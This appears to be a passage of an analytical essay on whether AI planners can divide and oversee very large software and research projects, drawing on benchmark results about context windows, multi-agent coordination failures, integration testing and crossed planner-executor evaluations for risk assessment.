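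Many of the tasks, such as sorting lists, multiplying and moving disks, are also standard exercises, and a model's training data contains many explanations of how to divide them. More realistic benchmarks don't always avoid this problem. Chen and colleagues cite work showing that a substantial share of the reported successes on SWE-bench, a set of real programming problems, came from weak tests or from solutions that had leaked into the training data.

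Perhaps most important, the answers are easy to check. MAKER's voting works because two correct replies are identical. Two good plans for a browser would rarely match, so a program couldn't count votes for them. Somebody would have to judge whether they amount to the same plan, or which is better, and that takes the foresight the vote was supposed to replace. Meyerson and colleagues list inexact matches among the problems to solve before extending their method from moves to ideas.

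### Why old failures may mislead

Some of these failures are out of date. GPT-3 is from 2020 and Llama 3 from 2024, and a model of late 2026 would presumably make few mistakes with a list of 90 words. A harness could also join the lists with a line of code. The Qwen3 models that reason before answering had already stopped repeating mistakes from the record, a tendency that had looked like a basic obstacle to long tasks.

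But progress in execution also makes these tests less informative about planning. The inequality d × m > u implies that a model gains less from dividing problems as it gets better at solving them whole. Division will start to help only on longer lists, and a small gain when a model chooses its own division may mean only that it no longer needs to divide the task. To test planning in current models, researchers would need tasks well beyond what the executor can do alone, and those are expensive to run and hard to grade.

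### In which tasks the cuts are the hard part

The share of the difficulty that comes from choosing how to divide a task depends on how many of the reasonable-looking divisions would fail. Suppose that in the earlier project, with 100 subtasks and a 37% chance that all the executors succeed, a planner picks blindly among the divisions that look reasonable.

| Share of reasonable-looking divisions that work | Success now | With flawless executors | With a flawless planner |
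|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 33% | 90% | 37% |
| 10% | 4% | 10% | 37% |

Better planning would hardly help if nearly every reasonable division of the task works, because almost all the difficulty is then in execution. The planner matters more than the executors if few of those divisions work.

The list, arithmetic and puzzle tasks, along with searches for many separate facts, all seem to belong in the top row. Choosing where to divide these tasks is a very small part of their difficulty, and a model with a short time horizon can probably do it. Everyday office tasks are probably closer to the top row than the bottom, but the only evidence is that the model's divisions helped slightly.

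A project belongs in the bottom row if a way of dividing it can look sensible and pass its early tests but fail late, like the browser design that computes every position once. Parnas's index program suggests that software has many such divisions, though a model can copy a division that works if the kind of program is familiar. None of these experiments measures how often a model would choose a good division for a new kind of program. The first position, that a planner must grasp the whole project, is most likely to be right for these new kinds.

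## Whether an AI planner can keep a large project in view

A new kind of project may need a planner who grasps all of it, but a large project doesn't fit in an AI planner's context window. At an assumed ten tokens a line, a million lines of code come to ten million tokens. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, released in November 2026, has a window of one million tokens, according to TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026). A planner with that window can see at most a tenth of the code at once and must rely on summaries, notes or searches for the rest. Carlini's compiler would just about fill one such window, while Cursor's browser, at three million lines, would fill thirty.

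A planner could read the code one window at a time, but it would miss any dependency between two pieces that never appear together. To avoid this, it could divide the code into 20 blocks of half a million tokens and read every pair of blocks, which takes 190 readings. At Fable 5.2's price of $8 per million tokens, that costs about $1,520, compared with $80 for reading everything once. Covering dependencies among three pieces would take 30 smaller blocks, 4,060 readings and about $32,500. A company could afford any of these once, but Cursor's agents made up to 1,000 changes an hour, so the results would soon be out of date. The model could also miss a dependency even when all the pieces involved were in the window.

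### Having the text and using it

A language model uses earlier text through a mechanism called attention. To produce each token, it scores the earlier tokens for relevance, turns the scores into weights that add up to 1, and mixes information from those tokens in proportion to the weights. Suppose one token matters and its score is higher by s than the scores of n others, which are all equally irrelevant. Its weight is

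e^s / (e^s + n)

When s is 10, the relevant token gets 69% of the weight among 10,000 others but only 2% among a million. This shows why finding the same fact can be harder in a longer text. It doesn't predict how well any model will do, because real models have many attention mechanisms working in parallel and in sequence, and training can make the scores more selective.

Combining facts is harder than finding one. If a question requires 20 facts and a model finds each one 95% of the time, independently, it finds all 20 only 36% of the time. A planner also often can't identify which facts it needs. Looking up what the layout code returns requires one passage, but checking whether any two parts of the browser rely on conflicting assumptions may require comparing every pair, and 500 parts form 124,750 pairs.

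Zhang, Kraska and Khattab (2025), in *Recursive Language Models*, tested GPT-5 on tasks that differ in how much of the text the answer depends on. The model could reliably find a single phrase in a long text. It scored 44% on questions that depended on nearly every entry in a list of 131,000 tokens. When the answer depended on nearly every *pair* of entries, it scored 0.1 out of 100, although the list was only 32,000 tokens long, well within GPT-5's context window of 272,000.

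### From lost facts to long texts

In 2023, Nelson Liu and colleagues found that models used information well when it was near the beginning or end of a long text, but less well when it was in the middle. They called this effect "lost in the middle". It suggested that the main problem was finding the information.

Du, Tian and colleagues (2025), in *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval*, found that failure to retrieve information only partly explains why models do worse on long inputs. They took short problems in maths, programming and general knowledge, and put irrelevant text between the facts and the question. To check that the model could find everything, they asked it to recite the problem word for word. At 30,000 tokens, Llama 3.1 8B recited 970 of 1,000 general-knowledge problems perfectly, but its accuracy in answering them fell by 24.2%. Accuracy also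 fell when the filler was only blank space, and even when the researchers blocked the model from attending to the filler.

The effect varied widely between models. With 30,000 tokens of blank space, GPT-4o lost 7 points on school maths and 1 on general knowledge. Gemini gained 6 on the maths, and Claude 3.5 lost 68 on general knowledge, which may be a quirk of that model. All of these models are now old, but the study is good evidence that a model can find every relevant fact and still reason worse because the text is long.

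Developers' own tests of newer models mostly measure how well a model finds information in a long text. In the eight-needle version of MRCR v2, a long conversation contains eight nearly identical requests, and the model has to reproduce the reply to a particular one. The table's figures for Gemini come from R&D World, those for Claude from All Things How, and those for the GPT models from OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*. The models are listed roughly in order of release.

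| Model | Shorter text | Up to about one million tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 77% (128K tokens) | 26.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 91.9% (256K) | 78.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 59.2% (256K) | 32.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 91.5% (256K to 512K) | 73.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 100% (256K to 512K) | 96.3% |

Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025, scored 18.5% at a million tokens, according to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.6 brings one million token context window*. So scores on this test rose from under 20% to over 95% in about a year, though not steadily. Opus 4.7 did far worse than the model it replaced, even though it was better at programming, where its score on SWE-bench Verified rose from 80.8% to 87.6%. Evidently a model can improve at ordinary programming tasks while getting worse at finding things in very long texts, perhaps because few of those tasks involve such texts.

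Scores on reasoning over long texts have also risen. In the GraphWalks test, a model receives a long list of links between points and must find, for example, which points lie a certain number of steps from a starting point. CodingFleet (2026), a vendor's blog, reports that GPT-5.5 scored 45.4% on one version at a million tokens. Google reports 95.2% for Gemini 4 Neon at lengths from 256,000 to a million tokens, according to NDTV Profit's *Google Rolls Out Gemini 4 Neon With One Million-Token Context Window*. The two scores may not cover the same questions or lengths, so the real gain could be smaller.

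Tests by outsiders give a less flattering picture, although they don't include the newest models. Huang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *ATLAS*, tested 26 models on eight kinds of task. Each model received one overall score for lengths from 8,000 to 128,000 tokens and another for lengths up to a million. The second was 24.3% lower on average. Opus 4.6 lost the least, 8.5%, and GLM-4.7 without reasoning lost the most, 60.5%. (These scores average over all the lengths in the range, so results at a million tokens are presumably worse. But the testers also cut the middle out of texts that were too long for a model's window, so some of the loss comes from small windows.)

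The losses depended heavily on the task. GPT-5.2's score for finding information fell from 88 to 47, while it still scored 98 at learning from examples in the text. Many models kept more of their ability to understand code than to find information, which is encouraging for planning software projects. But the correlation between models' scores on these two tasks was only 0.07 at 128,000 tokens, so an excellent result on MRCR is almost no evidence of how well a model understands a large program.

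Scores also fall when the questions get harder, even if the text is no longer. *Understanding Axes of Difficulty For Long Context Tasks Via PredicateLongBench* (2026) tested GPT 5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Opus 4.6 and other models on texts of 128,000 to 365,000 tokens. The best models did quite well on several of the basic versions, but every model's performance collapsed as the questions became more difficult.

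### What summaries and notes leave out

Since no window holds a project of ten million tokens, something has to select what the planner reads. *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain* (2026) describes such selection with a function Π. If x is everything written so far, Π(x) is the part that the model reads at the next step. The function must satisfy

Π(Π(x)) = Π(x)

so looking again at the selected part reveals nothing more. If the selection leaves out a detail that matters, a planner can't recover it by thinking harder about what it has. It has to go back to x.

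The most common method for keeping a large project in view is compaction, in which the model summarises its earlier work whenever its context window fills and continues from the summary. OpenAI acknowledges that each compaction can lose details about why a fix failed or how a component behaves. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026), a review of how AI agents fail, reports that in long programming sessions agents increasingly reread files, repeat calls that have already failed, and write redundant summaries that take up more of the window.

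Notes let an agent save particular facts without repeatedly compressing everything. With GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI introduced an experimental version in which the agent keeps notes from one window to the next and can also search its earlier windows, so it can recover a test result it never wrote down. This improves on compaction alone because nothing is permanently lost. But the agent still needs a reason to search, and a planner that doesn't suspect a connection between layout and scripting won't look for one.

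How a harness handles memory can greatly affect performance. Willison (2026) notes in *GPT-6 Astra* that Astra scored 62.7% on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar interactive puzzles, with the standard harness. With a harness that preserved its earlier reasoning and compacted long conversations, it scored 99.9% and cost less to run. The comparison doesn't show how much each change contributed, and winning a puzzle requires remembering much less than building a browser does.

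### Separate windows for subagents

A planner can also keep its window small by delegating subtasks and reading only short reports on them. Suppose a job has ten subtasks, each of which generates 50,000 tokens of work. One agent that does them all ends with 500,000 tokens in its window. If ten subagents each receive a 3,000-token brief and return a 2,000-token report, each subagent's window holds at most 55,000 tokens and the planner's reaches 50,000. The largest window is about a ninth as big, while the total across all windows rises by a fifth to 600,000 tokens.

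Piriyakulkij, Lawrence and colleagues (2026) argue in *Subagents vs Agent Skills* that this is a good trade because the peak amount of text in any one window matters, not the total across windows. They cite research that attributes the decline in reasoning to a limit on how much information attention can carry across a long text. If that is right, reasoning gets worse as a single window fills up.

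Researchers tested agents on 64 long tasks, with packages of instructions for doing parts of each task. The main agent either loaded a package into its own context window and followed it, or handed the work to a subagent that had the package. With the stronger models, subagents lowered peak context use on over 80% of tasks but used substantially more tokens in total. When the researchers filled the window with irrelevant tools, performance fell less with subagents.

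But subagents did better only when each package specified exactly what the subagent needed and what it would return. One package, for example, takes a security scanner's report and a severity level, and returns a list of records with eight named fields. The original packages were written by people and mostly lacked such specifications. With those, loading the instructions into the main window worked as well as using subagents, or better, for every model.

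Those statements came from tasks that had already been solved. The researchers first ran an agent on all 87 tasks in the benchmark, three times each, and then had AI models write packages from the successful runs. They got packages for 64 tasks and dropped the rest. The models writing the packages could therefore see which information had to pass between the parts of each task. The experiment shows that separate windows help once the interfaces are known, but not that a planner can work out the interfaces for a project nobody has finished.

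Separate context windows also hide information by design. In the example, the main agent reads only 20,000 tokens of reports on 500,000 tokens of work. If the third subagent discovers something that matters to the eighth, the eighth learns of it only if the third includes it in its report. Such omissions do more harm the more the parts depend on one another's internal details.

### Questioning a text by program

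Zhang and colleagues' recursive language models keep the whole text available without putting it in the window:

1. A program stores the text as a variable. The model receives only its length, a short extract from the beginning, and instructions for reaching the rest.
2. The model writes code to search the text or cut it into pieces.
3. The code can send pieces to other copies of a model, if necessary in a loop that covers every piece or every pair.
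4. The answers go into new variables, and the model sees only a short extract of whatever the code prints.
5. The model writes more code until it has an answer.

The researchers compared this with other methods, all using GPT-5, on four kinds of question. A smaller model, GPT-5-mini, read the pieces, and an even smaller one wrote the summaries for the compaction method, which probably put that method at a disadvantage. OpenCode is an ordinary programming agent. Scores are out of 100.

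| Method | Code, 23K to 4.2M tokens | Research, 6M to 11M | Whole list, 131K | All pairs, 32K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text in the window | 24 | 0 | 44 | 0.1 |
| Compaction | 58 | 70.5 | 46 | 0.1 |
| OpenCode with the text in a file | 64 | 94 | 52 | 4.8 |
| Recursive, one level of calls | 62 | 91.3 | 56 | 58 |
| Recursive, up to three levels | 58 | 92 | 58 | 76 |

The research questions required facts from a few documents among a thousand. Compaction did fairly well on them, and an agent that could search a file did better than the recursive method. Compaction didn't help at all on the pairs questions, because every entry mattered and a summary has to drop most of them. The recursive method did far better than the others on these questions, and it cost about 33 cents a question with one level of calls. The gain is large enough to trust, even though there were only 20 pairs questions.

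The pairs task still leaves out a difficult part of a planner's job, which is working out what to look for. Each question states the kind of pair to find, so the model only has to write a loop that checks for it. Nobody tells a planner building a browser to look for scripts that move an element and immediately read its position. The planner could have copies of a model read every pair of modules and report anything suspicious, but the copies would have to recognise the problem without being told what it was, and the planner would have to sort out the false alarms.

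Answering the questions about code is closer to what a planner does, since they ask how parts of a real program work. The recursive method did no better on these than searching a file, and both got about a third of the multiple-choice questions wrong. GPT-5 came out in August 2025, and a newer model would probably do better with any of these methods.

### Managers work from summaries too

No human manager has a whole project in view either. The head of a large software company hasn't read most of its code, and relies on reports, conversations and a rough picture of how the parts fit together. If managers can direct projects this way, it seems unfair to require an AI planner to read every line. In Simon's example of a building, one thermometer per room was enough, and a good summary of each module may likewise be enough where the modules are nearly independent.

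An AI planner may have an advantage over a human one. At 250 words a minute, a person would take about 50 hours to read a million tokens of English, and would forget most of the wording. A model can load that much in minutes, as Greenblatt expected when he suggested that AIs might be unusually good at taking over from one another. It can also load a different tenth of the project the next day.

Human managers, however, can draw on memory and colleagues, while a fresh copy of a model has only what is in its context window. Many managers have worked on the project for years, and a remark in a meeting can remind them of a detail that no report mentions. They also have colleagues who understand more than their own part of the project and will object to a bad decision.

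The main difficulty, as when GPT-3 summarised novels, is that someone has to write the summary before knowing what it will be needed for. Suppose a planner compresses ten million tokens into half a million, so that one detail in 20 survives. Suppose also that noticing the clash between layout and scripting requires one particular detail from each. If the summaries keep details at random, both survive 0.25% of the time. If the summariser is good at judging what may matter later and has a 50% chance of keeping each of the two, both survive 25% of the time. Summarising well takes the same foresight as dividing the task well, because both require guessing which connections will matter.

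This objection is weaker for software than for many other kinds of work, because the code remains in its files after the planner has summarised it. A planner that suspects two modules clash can read both in full within minutes. But a planner that reads only the summary loses the chance to notice the clash by accident. In a negotiation or a laboratory, by contrast, a detail that nobody wrote down may be impossible to recover.

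### Whether newer models are outgrowing the limit

Models' ability to find facts within a context window has improved so quickly that it may soon stop being a serious limit. Willison thinks OpenAI may have solved one of the old problems with long texts. But OpenAI reported its near-perfect scores itself, and the drop from Opus 4.6 to Opus 4.7 suggests that new models won't always keep the gains. Reasoning over many facts also seems to be improving, but there is less evidence for the newest models, and the independent tests of older ones found that performance fell steeply on hard questions.

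Models are also getting better at managing their own memory. Zhang and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen3-8B, on 1,000 examples of a larger model working recursively. Its scores on their four tasks, which came from different fields than the examples, rose by a median of 28%. Google's *Introducing Gemini 4 Neon* describes a model that rereads files less often and compacts long sessions reliably, but gives no measurements for either claim.

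Context windows have barely changed in size since 2024, when Google's models already offered one million tokens and, in some cases, two million. Gemini 4 Neon and Claude Fable 5.2 both have windows of one million. Projects, meanwhile, can now grow much faster. Cursor's agents wrote over a million lines of code in about a week, which at ten tokens a line is enough to fill a one-million-token window roughly every 17 hours.

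## How errors in the division of work are found when the pieces are joined

A planner that sees only part of a project will miss some dependencies. How much this matters depends on how much work it takes to find and fix them once the pieces are joined and the result fails. Suppose a division of the work has a 10% chance of being wrong, and the planner could make sure it was right by thinking for another 20 hours. If a mistake would be found within days and take 50 hours to fix, the extra thinking would save only 5 hours of rework on average, so the planner should guess. If it would be found after months and take 1,000 hours to fix, the thinking would save 100 hours on average and be worth doing. Much of the disagreement between the first position and the other three is about which case is more common.

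### Correct parts that fail together

In 1999 NASA lost the Mars Climate Orbiter because one program reported the effect of the thrusters in pound-force seconds and another read the numbers as newton-seconds, a unit about 4.45 times smaller. Each program could have passed any test that used its own units.

Unstated assumptions are harder to spot than units. Xia, Wu and Park (2026), in *Passes Alone, Fails Together*, give the example of a service that keeps prices in a database:

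1. One programmer adds a cache, which stores prices that someone has recently looked up. She also changes the existing update function so that it removes a price from the cache whenever the price changes.
2. Another programmer, who hasn't seen the cache, adds a function that changes many prices at once by writing directly to the database.
3. A customer looks up a price of 100, which goes into the cache. The new function then lowers the price to 80, but the next customer still sees 100.

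One programmer's price cache and another's code for changing prices each work alone, and the two changes merge without conflict. The cache must now be cleared whenever a price changes, but the second programmer had no way of knowing this.

Timing can cause similar trouble. *When Sub-Agents Work in Parallel* (2026) describes two agents that each deleted and recreated the same temporary location for their own tests. Each agent's tests would presumably have passed if the other had been idle.

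### How many interfaces can go wrong

A task divided into n parts has n(n − 1)/2 possible interfaces, one for each pair of parts, so 100 parts have 4,950. A good division leaves most pairs unconnected. If each of the 100 parts connects to only four others, there are 200 interfaces. If each interface has a 1% chance of a hidden mismatch, there will be two mismatches on average, compared with about 50 if every pair were connected. Workers can probably repair two mismatches as they find them, but with 50, many of the repairs will interfere with one another.

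However, a plan can't guarantee that two parts won't affect each other. No plan would have connected the two agents that used the same temporary location. Some failures appear only when three changes are combined, and 100 parts form 161,700 groups of three. Nobody can inspect them all, but running the whole program tests them all at once, at least in the situations the test covers.

### What a test of the whole provides

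An end-to-end test runs the complete program as a user would and compares the result with what should happen. A worker who has read only a browser's networking code can open a page in it, compare that with the same page in an established browser, and see that a menu is in the wrong place without knowing why. Someone with a view of the whole program decided earlier what the right result was, so workers without that view can use the test to find errors.

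In *When Are Parallel Subagents Effective for Coding?*, Lyu, Yin and Zhang (2026) show that progress looks different when tests cover the whole program rather than separate modules. They compared a single agent with a group, meaning a main agent that could delegate to subagents, on 30 programming projects from each of two benchmarks. NL2Repo tests each module separately, and after five minutes the group using GPT-5.6 Sol had passed 47% of the tests and the single agent 17%. ProgramBench tests the whole program, and after five minutes neither had passed any tests. None could pass until an agent had written the file that connects the modules, which the group typically did later than the single agent. By the end of the projects, groups were ahead by 1 to 5 points, at 2.6 to 3.8 times the cost.

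ProgramBench also gives agents a working copy of the program they have to rebuild, so they can compare their version with it. The researchers read 17 single-agent runs on hard tasks, and in every one the agent stopped right after one of its own checks had passed. When the agent rebuilt a database tool, its tests never connected to a database. Adding one sentence telling the agent to probe the working copy first raised its average score on 16 hard tasks by 6.7 points and cost 50% more. Subagents raised it by 8.8 points at nearly four times the cost. (The median gains were only 1.3 and 4.9 points, so a few tasks account for much of the improvement.) With the newer GPT-6.1 Sol, the single agent worked longer before stopping, and subagents added just 2.8 points. Part of the apparent benefit of dividing the work therefore probably came from checking it more.

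### Greenblatt's large projects

In *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, Greenblatt gives a similar explanation for why models do so well on large programs that are easy to check. The AI writes tests, then spends a very long time changing its program to pass more of them. A bad decision does limited damage because the tests soon show that something is wrong. Several AIs can also write tests separately, which makes it less likely that one misunderstanding ruins the project.

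Greenblatt tried this on two programs that he thought would each take people 3 to 30 years of labour. One result was better than, or nearly as good as, a large closed-source program in some respects, though it had bugs and missing features. The other was impressive but mostly worse than the best open-source equivalent. The AI often prioritised poorly and tended to treat the work as finished before trying any serious improvements, so he had to push it to continue. He hasn't said what the programs were, so nobody else can check how good they are.

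The AI did much worse when checking was slow or when progress required new ideas. On an AI research task, it had to improve something people had already optimised well, and it made between a few days' and just over a week's progress. It mostly made small adjustments and spent a lot of time waiting for experiments to finish.

Greenblatt thinks AI performance drops most between tasks the AI can easily check itself and tasks only its developers can readily check. The further drop to tasks that are hard for anyone to check seems much smaller to him. If he is right, being able to test during the work matters a great deal, beyond any help that tests give in training. But these are his impressions from a few projects, and the research task differed from the programs in other ways besides how easy it was to check.

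### Bad cuts, bad communication and bad work

When joined pieces fail, the fault may lie in the division, the communication or the execution. In the example of the prices, the planner could have given both changes to one programmer, or the first programmer could have told the second about the cache, or the second might have known about the cache and forgotten to clear it. Often more than one correction would have prevented the failure, so singling out one fault as the cause is partly arbitrary. For this reason, *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) allows several labels for each failure.

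Two experiments keep the model and the work the same and change only whether one agent or two do it. *CooperBench* (Khatua, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) contains 652 pairs of small programming tasks that require changes to overlapping code. Two agents did one task each and could message each other. *Decentralized Multi-Agent Coordination and Communication in Shared Codebases* (Mediratta, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) uses 155 harder pairs, and in the comparison below neither agent knew about the other. Some of these harder pairs needed a shared interface, and others led to incompatible edits of the same code, although a solution to both tasks existed.

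| Tasks | Model | One agent does both | Two agents do one each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overlapping features | GPT-5 | 48% | 28% |
| Overlapping features | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 47% | 26% |
| Shared interface | Claude Opus 4.8 | 86% | 57% |
| Incompatible edits | Claude Opus 4.8 | 62% | 16% |

A lack of programming skill can't explain these gaps, since a single copy of the same model did much better. In effect, the table shows how much one bad division of the work lowers performance. The researchers chose the tasks because they interfered with each other, and a planner who knew the code would have given both to one agent. The results therefore don't show how often planners divide work this badly.

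Letting the agents message each other hardly helped. GPT-5 pairs succeeded 27.9% of the time whether or not they could. Messages reduced conflicts over who edited which lines, but a program could repair many of those conflicts. In one failure, two agents exchanged ten messages and over 3,000 words, mostly about line numbers. They never settled whether a new option should be on or off by default, and one of them got it wrong.

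Khatua and colleagues read 50 failures and attributed 42% to agents disregarding what their partner had clearly told them, 32% to agents breaking promises, and 26% to communication problems such as unanswered questions. By this count, most of the failures were closer to bad execution of a shared plan than to missing information. Mediratta and colleagues likewise found that agents often discussed the right subjects but read messages too late or didn't do what they had agreed to do.

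On 46 of the tasks, success fell as agents were added, from 68.6% with two agents to 46.5% with three and 30.0% with four. If every agent had the same independent chance of causing a failure, success would be about 57% with three agents and 47% with four. If every pair of agents did instead, it would be about 32% and 10%. The actual rates fall between these predictions, which suggests that interfaces between agents caused some of the extra failures, though the sample is small.

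Complete and timely information about other changes can help a lot. Xia and colleagues used real functions from the Django web framework to build tasks with two changes, one of which altered a function the other relied on. The changes clashed in 105 of 108 runs when the agent didn't know about the other change. When the agent received a short message describing it, 89 of 108 runs succeeded. But the messages came from a program with exact information about the change, and agents describing their own unfinished work would presumably do worse.

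Only 1 of 834 runs on pairs of tasks from Django's history showed a clash. The researchers first counted many more because they had run more tests on the merged changes than on the separate ones. The figure may be low because people had already reviewed these changes, so it is unclear how often clashes happen in new work.

The broadest study is an older one, *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (2025), in which Cemri, Pan and colleagues sorted failures in 1,642 runs of seven multi-agent systems into 14 kinds. They classed 44% as problems with system design, 32% as misalignment between agents, and 24% as problems with checking. These categories don't separate communication from execution very well. The most common kinds were repeating a step (15.7%) and acting against one's own reasoning (13.2%), which a lone agent could also do. Withholding information made up less than 1%.

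None of the 14 kinds of failure is a badly chosen division of the task, possibly because developers had fixed the agents' roles in advance in systems such as ChatDev, which imitates a software company. Adding a check on whether the finished program met its overall goal improved ChatDev's success rate by 15.6%, while clarifying the roles improved it by 9.4%. The existing checks had been superficial. One chess program had passed because it compiled, without being tested against the rules of chess.

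More recent teams of agents usually produce something that runs. *An Empirical Study of Coordination Mode as the First-Class Citizen* (2026) reports that 86% of the failed items in systems built from scratch still earned partial credit. In a typical fault, deleting a user's account ended the login but left the user's messages in place. The study attributes the failures more to incomplete integration and poor agreements between agents than to coding.

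### Tracing a failure to a cut

A failed end-to-end test shows that there is an error but not where it is. Ought's relay on step numbers, for example, ended with one wrong line still in the program, even though the website could check any answer.

Faults are much easier to locate when workers join the parts one at a time and test after each addition. If they join 100 parts at once and a test fails, the fault could lie in any of the 4,950 pairs. If they test after each addition, a new failure probably involves the newest part, which leaves at most 99 pairs to check. But testing every addition can cause delays, as Cursor found with its merging agent.

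Workers can find a faulty part much faster if they have a reliable version of every part. When one of 100 parts is faulty, they can replace half of the parts, test, and repeat, which finds the fault in about seven tests. Carlini used an established compiler to do something similar with the files of the Linux kernel, but a new kind of program has no reliable versions to substitute.

A worker who finds the two parts that clash may still not see that the division is wrong. Xia and colleagues point out that diagnosing a clash requires understanding both changes. Suppose a page fails in the browser because a script read an old position. A worker who knows only the layout code could add an exception that recomputes positions on pages like that one. The test would pass, but the rule of computing positions once would remain, and the next page that failed for the same reason would need another exception.

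A bad division of work is often easy to fix if someone joins the parts early. *When Sub-Agents Work in Parallel* describes a case in which agents built related components without agreeing on how they would interact. The first test of the components together produced nine failures, and the main agent had to reconcile the components, but little other work depended on them yet.

### Work without a test of the whole

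Tests can be very effective when someone else supplies them. Mediratta and colleagues' single agent, given access to the benchmark's tests, solved 98% of the pairs with incompatible edits and all of the pairs with a shared interface. But whoever wrote those tests already had a solution that satisfied both tasks. In a rebuild, an existing program can take the place of such tests, as existing browsers would for most of a new browser.

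Agents may have to write their own tests for a new kind of program, and they often test the wrong thing. In *Benchmarking Coding Agents under Evolving Requirements* (2026), 75.3% of failed runs either left out a relevant check of what the user would run or tested a stand-in for it. For example, an internal function passed its test while the live service kept its old behaviour.

A planner's misunderstanding can also affect the tests. A planner who believes that the browser needs to compute each position only once is unlikely to test a page where some positions must be recomputed. Having several AIs write tests helps only if they don't all share that belief.

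In research, strategy and the design of institutions, there is often no way to test the whole, or no test that gives a result in time. Every experiment in a research programme can be sound even though the researchers are pursuing the wrong question, and it may take years for anyone to notice. A government can't try one strategy, then go back and try another under the same conditions. People use pilot studies, expert reviews and war games instead, but designing and judging these also takes foresight.

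The original American rules for choosing a president gave each elector two votes and made the runner-up vice-president. This worked while there were no organised parties. But in 1800 the winning party's electors all voted for both of its candidates. The two tied with 73 votes each, and the House of Representatives needed 36 ballots to choose between them. A rehearsal might not have revealed the problem, because people who didn't expect parties would probably have rehearsed without them.

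## Testing planners and executors separately in risk assessments

A model that fails a long task may have planned it badly or executed a good plan badly, and it gets the same score either way. A risk assessor needs to know which happened. If the model plans badly but executes well, a capable person could do the planning and get a lot of dangerous work out of it. If it plans well but executes badly, it may become dangerous as soon as it can hand the work to a better executor, such as another company's model.

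### Crossing planners with executors

An assessor can separate the two abilities by pairing every planner with every executor on the same projects. The invented scores below show the percentage of projects each pair finishes, with pairs drawn from two models, A and B, and a group of skilled people.

| Planner | A executes | B executes | People execute | Row average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 20 | 10 | 30 | 20 |
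| Model B | 60 | 20 | 70 | 50 |
| Skilled people | 70 | 15 | 80 | 55 |
| Column average | 50 | 15 | 60 | 42 |

In an ordinary end-to-end test, each model both plans and executes, so A and B both score 20 and look equally capable. The row averages show that B plans almost as well as the people do and that A plans badly. The column averages show that A executes well and B executes poorly. If a skilled person planned for A, its score would rise from 20 to 70.

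The averages don't explain every score. In general,

score(p, e) = m + a_p + b_e + c_pe

where m is the average of the whole table, a_p is how far planner p's row average lies above m, and b_e is the same for executor e's column. The interaction term, c_pe, is whatever remains. When people plan for B, the averages predict a score of about 55 + 15 − 42 = 28. The actual score is 15, so the interaction is about −13.

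B even does slightly better with its own plans than with the experts'. This could happen if the experts leave out details that a stronger executor could fill in but B can't. For example, an expert might write "update the layout when a script changes it" and expect the executor to know which parts of the browser that affects, while B's own plans name those parts.

Interactions are expensive to measure. B's plans improve on A's by 40 points when A executes but by only 10 when B does. With 30 separate projects in each cell, the margin of error on that 30-point difference is about 29 points, so the assessor could barely tell it from zero. The whole table would take 270 projects. If each cost nearly $20,000, as Carlini's compiler did, the total would be about $5.4 million, excluding labor.

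It also helps to know how well an executor does with no plan, because a plan can do harm. Liu, Dehghan and colleagues (2026), in *From Plan to Action*, examined 21,120 runs by programming agents and found that a poor plan hurt performance even more than having no plan. *DCAS* (2026) describes an experiment that keeps the executor, its harness and the tasks fixed. The executor repairs a reported fault in a program under three conditions: with no plan, with a plan of at most eight steps that it wrote itself, and with a plan from a stronger model.

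### What happens when researchers swap the models

Several groups have run small versions of the crossed test. Dong, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *PEAR*, used 84 everyday tasks such as planning a trip or paying a bill. Their results for two Google models show a large interaction:

| Planner | Gemini 2.5 Flash executes | Gemini 2.0 Flash executes |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 64% | 41% |
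| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 34% | 30% |

Upgrading the planner added about 31 points with the newer executor and 11 with the older one. A risk assessment that assumed no interaction between planner and executor would have used the other three pairs' scores to predict 45% for the best pair. That pair scored 64%, and underestimating capability is the more dangerous error in a risk assessment.

Planning also mattered more than execution in OpenAI's models. Pairs scored between 68% and 72% with GPT-5 as the planner, but only 49% to 58% with GPT-5-nano, the smallest version. When GPT-5 planned, GPT-5-nano was as good an executor as the largest version. For DeepSeek's models, the choice of planner and executor hardly mattered, since all four pairs scored between 75% and 79%.

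*Does The Way You Plan Matter?* points the other way. Its 158 web tasks were ones that five models had never solved without a separate plan, in 25 attempts at each task. The researchers tried all nine pairings of three models and four ways of writing a plan. Averaged over the four, these are the percentages of tasks that each pair solved at least once in five attempts:

| Planner | GPT-4.1 mini executes | Qwen2.5-VL 72B executes | Gemini 2.5 Flash executes | Row average |
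|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | 4.8 | 5.7 | 9.0 | 6.5 |
| Qwen2.5-VL 72B | 5.4 | 3.7 | 7.3 | 5.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 5.1 | 4.3 | 7.3 | 5.5 |
| Column average | 5.1 | 4.5 | 7.9 | 5.8 |

Changing the executor moved the average by more than three points, and changing the planner moved it by one. One point represents fewer than two tasks, so GPT-4.1 mini's lead as a planner could easily be chance. Gemini's lead as an executor is more convincing because it had the highest average with all four kinds of plan.

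The two studies' results may conflict because their planners had different jobs. Dong and colleagues' planner could use the results of each step to plan again, so it kept correcting the executor. The planner in the web study wrote one plan from the request and a picture of the first page, and received no information about what happened next.

In *Planner Matters!*, Wu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) also let the planner revise its plan at every step and found that planning mattered most. They split web tasks between a planner, an executor and a memory manager, and enlarged one model at a time. Success rose with the logarithm of model size, with a slope of 16.0 for the planner, 12.0 for the executor and 5.6 for the memory manager. Enlarging all three together gave a slope of 15.6, slightly less than enlarging the planner alone, so these estimates are rough. A planner that chooses the next subgoal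 after every click does some of what other studies count as execution, so planner scores from different tests are comparable only if the planners did similar work.

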